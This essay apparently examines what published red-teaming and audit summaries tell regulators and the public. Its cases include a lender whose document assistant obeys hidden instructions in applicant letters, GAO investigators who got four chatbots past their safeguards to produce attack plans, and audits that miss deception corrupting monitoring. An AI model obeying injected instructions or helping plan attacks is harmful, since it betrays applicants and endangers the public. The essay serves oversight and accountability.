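Economists argue that a company with good news will publish it, so readers should assume that a silent company has bad news. They call the process "unravelling" because each company that speaks up makes silence harder for the others to maintain. This argument would help readers of selective summaries.

In a simple example, five lenders have assistants that obey hidden instructions in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of attempts. Each lender knows its own figure and may publish it or stay silent, but may not lie. If they all stay silent, readers assume the average, 20%, so the lenders at 0% and 10% gain by publishing. The other three then average 30%, so the 20% lender publishes too. The last two average 35%, so the 30% lender also publishes. Only the 40% lender stays silent, and readers can infer from its silence that its figure is the worst.

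The argument fails when readers don't know which lenders ran the test. For example, there might be five more lenders that have no figure to publish because they never tested for hidden instructions, which their assistants obey 20% of the time on average. The three best tested lenders still publish their figures, but the lenders at 30% and 40% can withhold theirs because readers can't tell them from the untested ones. Readers should now expect a rate of about 24% from a lender that publishes no figure, so the 30% lender would look worse if it published.

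Readers of a public summary often can't tell why it doesn't mention something. The lender's summary doesn't list what the testers tried, so if it doesn't mention leaks of personal data, the testers may have found none, the lender may have left out what they found, or nobody may have looked. A company with a good result might also leave it out to avoid giving attackers ideas, which makes omissions even harder to interpret.

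How much of the system the testers covered also matters. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where 99% of residents report that they have had no burglary, so burglary is probably rare there. If only 10% had answered, the same count of zero would be much weaker evidence.

Auditors can draw conclusions from missing information more easily than the public can, because they know what they asked for. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) recommends that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditing standards already provide. It also recommends giving the company a fair way to dispute those conclusions. For the most demanding audits, it proposes looking for omissions by sampling logs at random, comparing public documents with private ones and paying whistleblowers.

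The public could draw similar conclusions if companies published a full list of the attacks their testers tried, with a result or a reason for withholding it for each one. Readers would then notice any missing result. The list could use broad categories, such as "hidden instructions in documents", that would help an attacker very little.

### Did the company fix the flaws, and is it still the same system?

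A summary that reports a serious flaw can be more reassuring than one that reports none. Suppose that only one serious flaw is possible, the testers find it, and the repair has a 90% chance of working. The system then has a 10% chance of still being flawed, compared with 15% after a clean full report. In practice, a system with one serious flaw may well have others, which would raise the risk above 10%. Still, readers shouldn't automatically prefer the company that reports fewer problems.

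The 90% figure needs a basis, though. Proof of a repair matters less when a company has its own reasons to make it. A lender has a fairly strong reason to fix a flaw that would lose it money to a fraudster. Its reason is much weaker when the flaw causes it to refuse people who would have repaid their loans, because those applicants bear most of the harm and the lender may never notice. Readers should therefore press hardest for retest results when the people harmed are outside the company.

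Later updates may undo the benefit of a successful repair. If each monthly update had a 5% chance of adding a serious flaw, as assumed earlier, four updates would raise the 15% back to about 30%. Brundage and colleagues list changes that can alter the risk but that users may never notice: a new tool, a looser filter, or a rule that sends some requests to a different model. They want auditors to name the version and settings each conclusion depends on, and they want the conclusion to lapse when these change.

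Companies might object that their systems change so often that a conclusion would lapse on publication. Brundage and colleagues accept that nobody has agreed which changes are big enough to matter. The lender could start with the changes that would make it call its testers back. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) go further and argue that evaluation should continue while a system is in use, because short tests reveal little about how it performs in the real world or whom it affects. They think US law on procurement and performance measurement already gives government agencies the authority to do this.

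### Can the reader interpret the result and act on it?

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests three questions for policymakers: what someone claims about a system, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim. The lender's "over 90%" figure passes this check because it covers only the original attacks, but most readers will take it to mean that the whole assistant is that much safer.

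Accurate numbers can also be hard to interpret. Manheim points out in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that a score of 90% could be excellent or merely good. Scores are more useful for comparing models, though the comparisons are noisy and become less reliable when developers train towards a known test. A reader of one lender's summary usually has nothing to compare its scores with.

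Readers can also mistakenly apply a correct result to something that wasn't tested. Brundage and colleagues describe auditors who examine a company's best-known product and miss a riskier one elsewhere. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. The lender's scoring model and document assistant might each pass a test, but a case officer who sees them agree might stop checking the file, even though both could have relied on the same forged payslip.

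A regulator or a business customer can press the lender for details or a fix, but a loan applicant can't, and may not have another lender to turn to. Applicants may not need to understand red-teaming if a regulator sees enough to act for them and has the power to do so, just as airline passengers don't need to understand engine inspections. But the lender's exercise is voluntary, so its applicants can't count on a regulator having that information or power.

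### Red-teaming as "security theater"

Security theatre makes people feel safer without making them much safer. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?*, a January 2024 paper by Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, concluded that companies and policymakers who treat red-teaming as an answer to every risk "verge on security theater", but it did not condemn red-teaming itself.

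One study examined six red-teaming exercises: five on models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and the public event at DEF CON. Every exercise found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Companies often gave few details of their fixes, so outsiders struggled to tell whether the fixes had worked. Only three of the six exercises published specific examples of harmful behaviour, and only one released its full set of 38,961 attacks.

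The absence of a blocked release among the six publicised cases is weaker evidence than it may seem. A developer that repairs a flaw may have no reason to hold back the model, and a model that was quietly abandoned would not appear among publicised cases. The lack of detail is a more serious problem, because without it readers cannot tell a repaired model from one released with the flaw still in it. Feffer and colleagues wanted companies to publish more about their exercises, including any significant risks they knowingly left untested.

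They also found that in every case red-teaming had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Microsoft's red team later accepted that "a healthy dose of skepticism" about such work was reasonable, and Bullwinkel and colleagues responded with examples from its operations. These examples support the claim that red-teaming finds flaws, but they don't settle whether anyone can learn from a public summary how many flaws remain.

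The formula above makes the charge of security theatre precise. If a company would publish the same reassuring summary whatever its testers found, r is zero and the summary is theatre, even if the test was excellent and taught the engineers a great deal. Feffer and colleagues wrote before outside evaluators won the publication rights that some had by late 2026, so their six cases are dated. Their criticism still applies to any company that writes its own summary and lets nobody check it.

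*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* is harsher, arguing that people worried about human extinction promoted evaluations by outsiders such as METR and Apollo Research, and that these ended up helping the AI companies. Manheim accepts many of the technical criticisms of evaluations but thinks it would be worse not to evaluate at all. Both could be right, since an evaluation can expose a dangerous flaw and also give the AI's developer good publicity. Which effect is larger depends partly on whether the evaluator can publish unfavorable findings.

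### The public-interest critique

Some critics raise concerns that better statistics would not resolve. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask whose interests an exercise protects and who decides what counts as a failure. They wrote it for the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, after interviewing 26 people and observing three public red-teaming events.

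Singh and colleagues found that organisers usually give a group of people access to a finished system, ask them to provoke bad behaviour and use the results to improve the system. Members of the public can take part, but they can only test what a company has already built and have no say in whether it should be built or what it should do. Singh and colleagues ask whether such an exercise protects the public or uses it as a resource. They also see some value in these events, which teach people how generative AI can fail.

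The testers and the lender's managers treated a wrongly approved loan as a serious failure. Applicants might have worried more about being wrongly refused, or about waiting three months for a correction. The lender excluded complaints from the exercise, so even a complete and honest summary would not address what may have been their main concern.

Applicants don't need to be security experts to help choose which harms the testers should look for, even if the exercise must have limits. A few people the lender had wrongly refused could probably have told it in an afternoon that complaints mattered. The 26 interviews can't establish how often companies overlook such harms, but they do show a problem that more attempts, better access and fuller summaries wouldn't fix.

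### Graded levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how thoroughly auditors examined a frontier developer. The audits would cover the whole company and include red-teaming as one method.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors could detect | What they could miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangers that standard tests bring out, and basic failures of safeguards | Dangers that take more skill to find, and any deliberate concealment |
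| 2, moderate | At least several months | Negligence, and test results that the company selected to look good | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Most concealment, and large training runs that the company didn't disclose | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading detection |

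In January 2026, the paper described level 1 as the best that anyone had achieved. It recommended level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The two higher levels were not yet feasible. Its rough cost estimates were $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the two higher levels.

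The public would receive a standardised summary of the audit's scope, level and conclusions. A company could write the summary itself if the auditor attested that it was fair. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. Readers could infer something about d in the formula from the level, and the attestation would raise r. This proposal is therefore the most useful of the proposals for readers who will never see the technical report.

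An assurance level describes how thoroughly the auditors looked, not how safe the company is. They could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards were terrible, yet the company might still advertise "level 2" as if it were a safety rating. An auditor's statement that a summary is fair is also less reliable if the company can replace the auditor next year. Several of the many authors credited on the paper proposing these levels work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems, which could gain from a larger market for audits. That is no reason to dismiss the proposal, but buyers should ask whether the extra assurance is worth the price.

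The lender can't spend $300,000 on an audit designed for frontier developers, but it could copy the format. Once its officers could see the original figures, it could publish something like this:

> We chose and paid four testers, who attacked our scoring model and document assistant for 20 days. They had documents and logs but could not see inside either model. They did not test for discrimination or examine how we handle complaints. They found that text in an applicant's letter could change the assistant's recommendation. After our repair, the original attacks worked in 5 of 240 attempts, and new attacks worked in 18 of 80. Officers now see the original figures beside each summary. These results will no longer apply if we replace the language model. The testers have read this summary and consider it fair.

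An applicant who suspected discrimination would learn from this version of the summary that nobody had tested for it, and could ask the lender or the regulator why.

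## What published summaries have given regulators and the public so far

Since July 2023, New York City has required a yearly outside audit with a public summary, but only for bias in hiring software. The first audits in Illinois are more than a year away. The other evidence comes from audits of online platforms, a study of how AI companies respond to evaluators, government tests of chatbots and security tests of banks.

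A summary can help a regulator without telling the public anything useful, and a company can fix a flaw that no summary mentions. There are therefore three separate questions: what officials learned, what the public learned and what changed in the tested systems.

| Exercise | What outsiders did | Resemblance to red-teaming | What the public received |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York bias audits | Compared selection rates by sex and race | Weak, because nobody attacks the tool | A summary on the employer's website, if the employer posted one |
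| EU platform audits | Checked compliance with the Digital Services Act | Weak | Reports without their confidential parts |
| US public exercises of 2024 | Tried to make language models misbehave | Strong | Mainly a description of the design |
| US covert chatbot tests of 2026 | Posed as ordinary users and asked for help with attacks | Strong | Results that don't show which chatbot did what |
| UK tests of banks (CBEST) | Attacked live systems as criminals might | Strong, but not aimed at AI | Pooled findings that name no bank |

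### New York's bias audits of hiring tools

Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions in New York City. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

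The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose the ranking software selects 60 of 200 men and 36 of 150 women for interviews. The selection rates are 30% and 24%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but lets them keep using the tool regardless of the result.

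These audits resemble annual external red-teaming in that an outsider does the work every year and the public sees only a summary, but they have little else in common. An auditor could report a perfect ratio for software that ranks a CV first whenever it contains a hidden instruction. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules also leave open how auditors get access to a tool, what evidence they collect and whether they examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. A red team would settle most of these questions in its rules of engagement.

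#### Most employers posted nothing

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about an automated hiring tool. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

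The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only software that carries enough weight in the decision, and employers judge that for themselves. Two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. When the researchers emailed the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said that the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, uses no such tool or has put the audit somewhere hard to find.

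The published audits were suspiciously favourable. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, if not most, violated that rule. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit.

The incentives could explain this. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a plaintiff could use a low ratio on the company's own website as evidence. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers hid bad results, but they found one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories. The employer didn't answer their questions, and it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

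#### What the posted audits left out

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, including audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

A later study found less favorable results than Wright and colleagues had, with 53% of the audits containing at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The two results are closer than they look, because an audit may contain dozens of ratios and a single low one is enough to include it in the 53%. The later study also had a larger sample.

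A more serious problem is that applicants often don't state their sex or race. In 83% of the audits, some of this information was missing, and in several it was missing for far more applicants than it was available for. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

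s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

The lower limit is reached if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group and the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit if it selected them all. If another 100 applicants in the example above had not stated their sex, the selection rate for women could be anywhere from 36/250, or 14%, to 136/250, or 54%. If the rate for men stayed at 30%, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.48 to 1.81, compared with the published 0.8.

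If all the unknown applicants belonged to one group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that this assumption is unlikely to be true. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share fell to 28%. Neither figure shows that the tools discriminated, but a reader who saw only the published ratio could not tell how uncertain it was.

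Some audits had little to do with how anyone used the tool. The law allows auditors to use invented "test data" when there isn't enough real data, and auditors did so in 16% of the reports. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. An auditor can also pool data from several employers and kinds of job, so an employer may post an audit that contains no data on its own applicants.

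Pooling can hide discrimination even when every number is correct. In this invented example, the software treats the two groups very differently in each job:

| Job | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Impact ratio of the less selected group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Office | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

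An employer that posted only the bottom row would appear to have a perfectly fair tool. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) covers a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass a bias audit and still discriminate by race and role.

Readers also had trouble following a tool from one year to the next. Some employers or auditors replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address, so the earlier results were lost. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and without version numbers they often couldn't tell whether the tool had changed between audits. They recommend a central public archive, a standard format and a ban on overwriting old audits. All three would be cheap, and red-team summaries would need them too.

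#### One violation or seventeen

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper reports that the department had examined 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

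The department had the summaries but missed most of what the Comptroller's staff found. Its commissioner at the time had already given the City Council one explanation. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) said that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. The city's technology office could have helped, but according to the Comptroller, the department did not consult it when judging possible violations.

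The department also relied on complaints, and Mayuga testified that it had received few. The low number is weak evidence that employers were obeying the law, because rejected candidates may not know that software ranked them. Also, when the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to complain about a hiring tool, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

The choice of companies was also odd. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. Every company on those lists had published an audit, so the department was checking employers that outsiders had already found and that had at least tried to comply.

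Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a firm that performs these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but they also give the department's side. The department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and pointed to its limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

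Enforcement may now become tougher. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget, more staff, a research and analytics division and an interest in algorithmic decisions. Those resources address the lack of expertise, but the department still won't know which employers use a tool unless it looks for them.

The regulator gained documents that it could have used much better. Researchers gained a useful dataset, at great effort, but job applicants gained very little. Even trained students often failed to find the audits within half an hour, and Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports they read explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Nobody has shown that the tools became fairer. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York but still used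 it elsewhere. That change protects applicants only in New York, and it doesn't show whether the software was biased.

### Audits of very large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Like the Illinois audits, these check whether the company complied with its obligations. Some of those obligations concern AI, because platforms must assess the risks of the systems that recommend posts and videos. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) lists the Act's audit requirement among several legal demands for audits and remarks that what it means to audit an AI often remains vague.

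The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments or negative. Unless it is positive without comments, the platform has a month to respond to the auditor's recommendations and must justify any it rejects. The platform then publishes the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential information and any passages that could weaken its security, undermine public security or harm users.

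Officials get much more information under these rules than they will in Illinois. The platform must send the complete reports to the European Commission and its national regulator, with its reasons for each removal. Officials can therefore see whether a company removed something because it was secret or because it was embarrassing.

The public can read the auditor's opinion and see which recommendations the platform accepted, which is more than New York's job applicants get. A researcher could also check whether the auditor repeats a recommendation in the next year's report. But a researcher who doubts an opinion can't check it if the platform removed the passage containing the evidence, and the platform has to explain the removal only to officials.

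There is much less evidence than in New York about what researchers have learned from these reports, or that the audits have changed any recommendation system. Someone would need to count how often auditors gave a negative opinion, how much the platforms removed and how many accepted recommendations they had carried out a year later. This is possible in principle because the reports are public, but it would still be hard to separate the effect of an audit from that of the Commission's investigations, which can end in large fines.

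### Do AI companies act on outside findings?

The best evidence about changes to frontier AI systems comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. The study covers 449 reports, not all about red-teaming, that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.

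The researchers narrowed these down to the findings that should have worried a company:

| Step | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| All findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of these, with no specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 |

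The researchers found no adequate public response to 86% of the significant findings. A response counted as adequate only if the company documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and said the measure was a response to the finding.

That is a demanding standard, and a company could fix a flaw without meeting it. It might make the repair quietly, or announce it without crediting anyone. Let f be the share of significant findings that companies really dealt with and c the share of those repairs that they publicly linked to the finding. The study measured only the product:

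f × c = 25/179 ≈ 14%

If companies credited outsiders for every fix, they dealt with only 14% of the findings. If they gave credit half the time, they dealt with 28%. For them to have dealt with 80%, they would have to have given credit for about one fix in six, which isn't absurd, since a company gains little by advertising that someone else found a flaw in its product. The study therefore shows that the public usually can't tell whether companies ignore evaluators, but it can't show that they do.

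The study may also overstate the effect of outside findings, because a company may credit an outsider for a repair it was already planning, and a documented safeguard may not work. It covers only published findings, so it misses anything evaluators told companies in private, including the reports METR wrote for each company before its public *Frontier Risk Report*.

Governments did little more with the findings. The researchers documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. They compared evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. A much smaller step would be for each company to publish a list of the outside findings it had received, marking each "fixed", "not fixed" or "disputed", so that readers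 would no longer have to guess how it had responded.

Companies occasionally publish such a response. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), which summarises an announcement by the company, CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and combined them in an attack that got past the product's protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed both vulnerabilities within one business day. The UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse in the same period. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of safeguards, models without any guardrails and internal guidance on safety policy.

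In this case, officials gained extensive access and the system changed quickly. But the public learned about it from the company, which chose the examples to show that its collaboration with governments works. Outsiders cannot tell from these examples how many other weaknesses the agencies reported or how long those took to fix.

### The US exercises of 2024

CAISI is part of NIST, which had its own experience with red-teaming in 2024. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes two linked American exercises from that autumn and one in Singapore. The non-profit Humane Intelligence helped run all three. All were proper red-team exercises, but only one closely resembled a company paying outsiders to attack its product.

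The first exercise was online and open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They attacked three language models in scenarios that NIST had designed. They tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, factual errors or nonsensical trips from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a film and television guide. Because spoilers do little harm, the exercise was more a trial of the method than a search for the worst a model could do.

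The 30 highest scorers made up the red team for an in-person exercise held alongside a security conference on October 24–26. Four companies or other AI model owners had applied to have their products attacked. The targets were office tools, including one that generated video and others that answered questions about documents. Two teams tried to produce failures in six categories of risk. They also judged whether NIST's list of generative AI risks was useful for planning an attack.

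NIST did not publish its report on this exercise. The organisers' paper refers only to an "undisclosed U.S. government partner". It describes the design in enough detail for an outsider to learn how to recruit a team, but it does not give success rates, the number of flaws or any account of repairs.

NIST presumably learned something about its risk list, and the owners of the four products could have learned how to improve them, but the public can't confirm either. There may have been good reasons to protect the companies, which had volunteered, but those reasons would not have prevented NIST from publishing what the testers thought of the risk list. Other companies use that list to plan their own tests and would have benefited from knowing its gaps.

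The Singapore exercise looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages. Its organisers say it produced data for new benchmarks and identified areas that the government is now examining. This helps the regulator and may improve later models. It is again unknown whether the tested models changed.

NIST has since shown that a government body can publish more, even when it cooperates with companies. Its account of the large prompt-injection competition, which developers sponsored, includes the main results.

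### Covert tests of four chatbots

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of the US Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without asking the companies to take part. These were the four most used platforms. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released to the public on November 18, 2026, describes the tests. Meyer (2026) reports in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that GAO's investigators posed as ordinary users.

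GAO chose two kinds of attack after talking to experts: a bombing with mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) says that GAO assigned the platforms to the two scenarios at random. In every test, the investigators triggered safeguards (refusals, removed text or suspended accounts) and then got around them with common techniques. Each platform produced a plan in less than 12 hours. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were feasible.

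GAO's test is much closer to red-teaming than a bias audit is. GAO picked an attacker and a harm, adapted its prompts when the chatbot resisted, and judged the result by what an attacker could do with it. The companies didn't choose the testers, the access or the timing, which avoided a weakness of the lender's exercise and of most tests of frontier models. But GAO's investigators had only the access any customer has, so they could not see which safeguard had failed or why.

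The results show that the safeguards on all four products could fail, but not how often. The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026), an automated comparison of the news coverage, reports that GAO tested each platform once and that the sample was not statistically significant. If the four products had the same chance p of failing such a test, the chance that all four would fail is p^4. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 0.47, so even on that generous assumption, the data are compatible with products that would have withstood half of such attempts.

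Even a single working attack proves that the attack is possible, whereas a single failure would have left open whether a better attacker could succeed. GAO also found that the information wasn't new. The chatbots assembled it into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months, so the finding is more about the speed of an attack than about secret knowledge.

GAO named the four products but labeled their results Platforms A to D, without saying which was which. Readers could not rank even the lettered platforms, because two were given one task and two the other. A parent or a company choosing a chatbot learned that a determined user could get around the safeguards on all four, but not which was safest. GAO published these results without the prompts, which suggests that a company could be equally open about its own results.

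Congress gained independent evidence that no company had edited, but no way to make anyone fix the problem, because GAO can't order a company to change its product. According to Bot Mutiny, company officials generally said they would keep improving safety, which is not evidence that they fixed anything. GAO's report was dated October 16 and became public in November, at least five months after some of the tests, so the companies may have changed the models for other reasons in the meantime. Repeating the same tests would show whether the safeguards now hold, but not whether GAO's report was the cause.

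### Pooled findings from tests of banks

Regulators can publish bad results without embarrassing the company tested. Under CBEST, a British scheme of threat-led penetration tests for banks and other important financial firms, the Bank of England and its fellow regulators see each firm's results and publish the weaknesses that recurred across firms, without naming the firms. These have included poorly configured systems, weak passwords and access controls, and staff who could be tricked into helping an attacker.

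CBEST tests are red-team exercises in the full sense, but their targets are ordinary computer systems. The regulator loses no information when findings are pooled for publication, because it keeps the detailed reports and can press each firm to fix its own weaknesses. Other firms learn what to check, while a bank's customers learn about the sector but nothing about their own bank. A list of common weaknesses also doesn't show how many firms fixed them, so the public evidence that CBEST has made banks safer is largely indirect. If the same weakness recurs year after year, either firms aren't fixing it or new firms keep making the same mistake.

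In August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published the results of red-team assessments at two critical-infrastructure organisations. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that one organisation's defenders stopped the simulated intrusion within minutes, while the other's received alerts but largely let the attack continue. CISA then let its testers carry on at the stronger organisation as if they had already broken in, and they gained full control of the central network accounts at both. Even from this short account, readers can learn that alerts are useless if nobody acts on them and that good defences against intrusion don't protect the systems inside, without knowing which organisations were tested.

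Pooling test results would suit AI systems such as the lender's, and it could show how common serious flaws are, which nobody knows for document assistants. Suppose a regulator had the systems of 20 lenders tested and the testers found a serious flaw in six. An applicant could then start from an estimate of about 30% that a lender's system has a serious flaw, although with only 20 lenders the plausible range would be roughly 12% to 54%. If the testers were known to miss 40% of serious flaws, the better estimate would be 0.30 / 0.60, or 50%.

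The regulator would write the summary, so a lender could not leave out a bad result, and no lender would risk its reputation by being tested. That would remove the main reason New York's employers may have hidden their audits. But applicants would not know whether their lender was among the six, and an unidentified lender would face no public pressure to fix anything. Pooled findings therefore depend on the regulator to follow up each case, and on there being enough firms to keep each one anonymous. With only three or four lenders in a market, customers and competitors might guess which one had the flaw. The same would be true of the handful of frontier AI developers.
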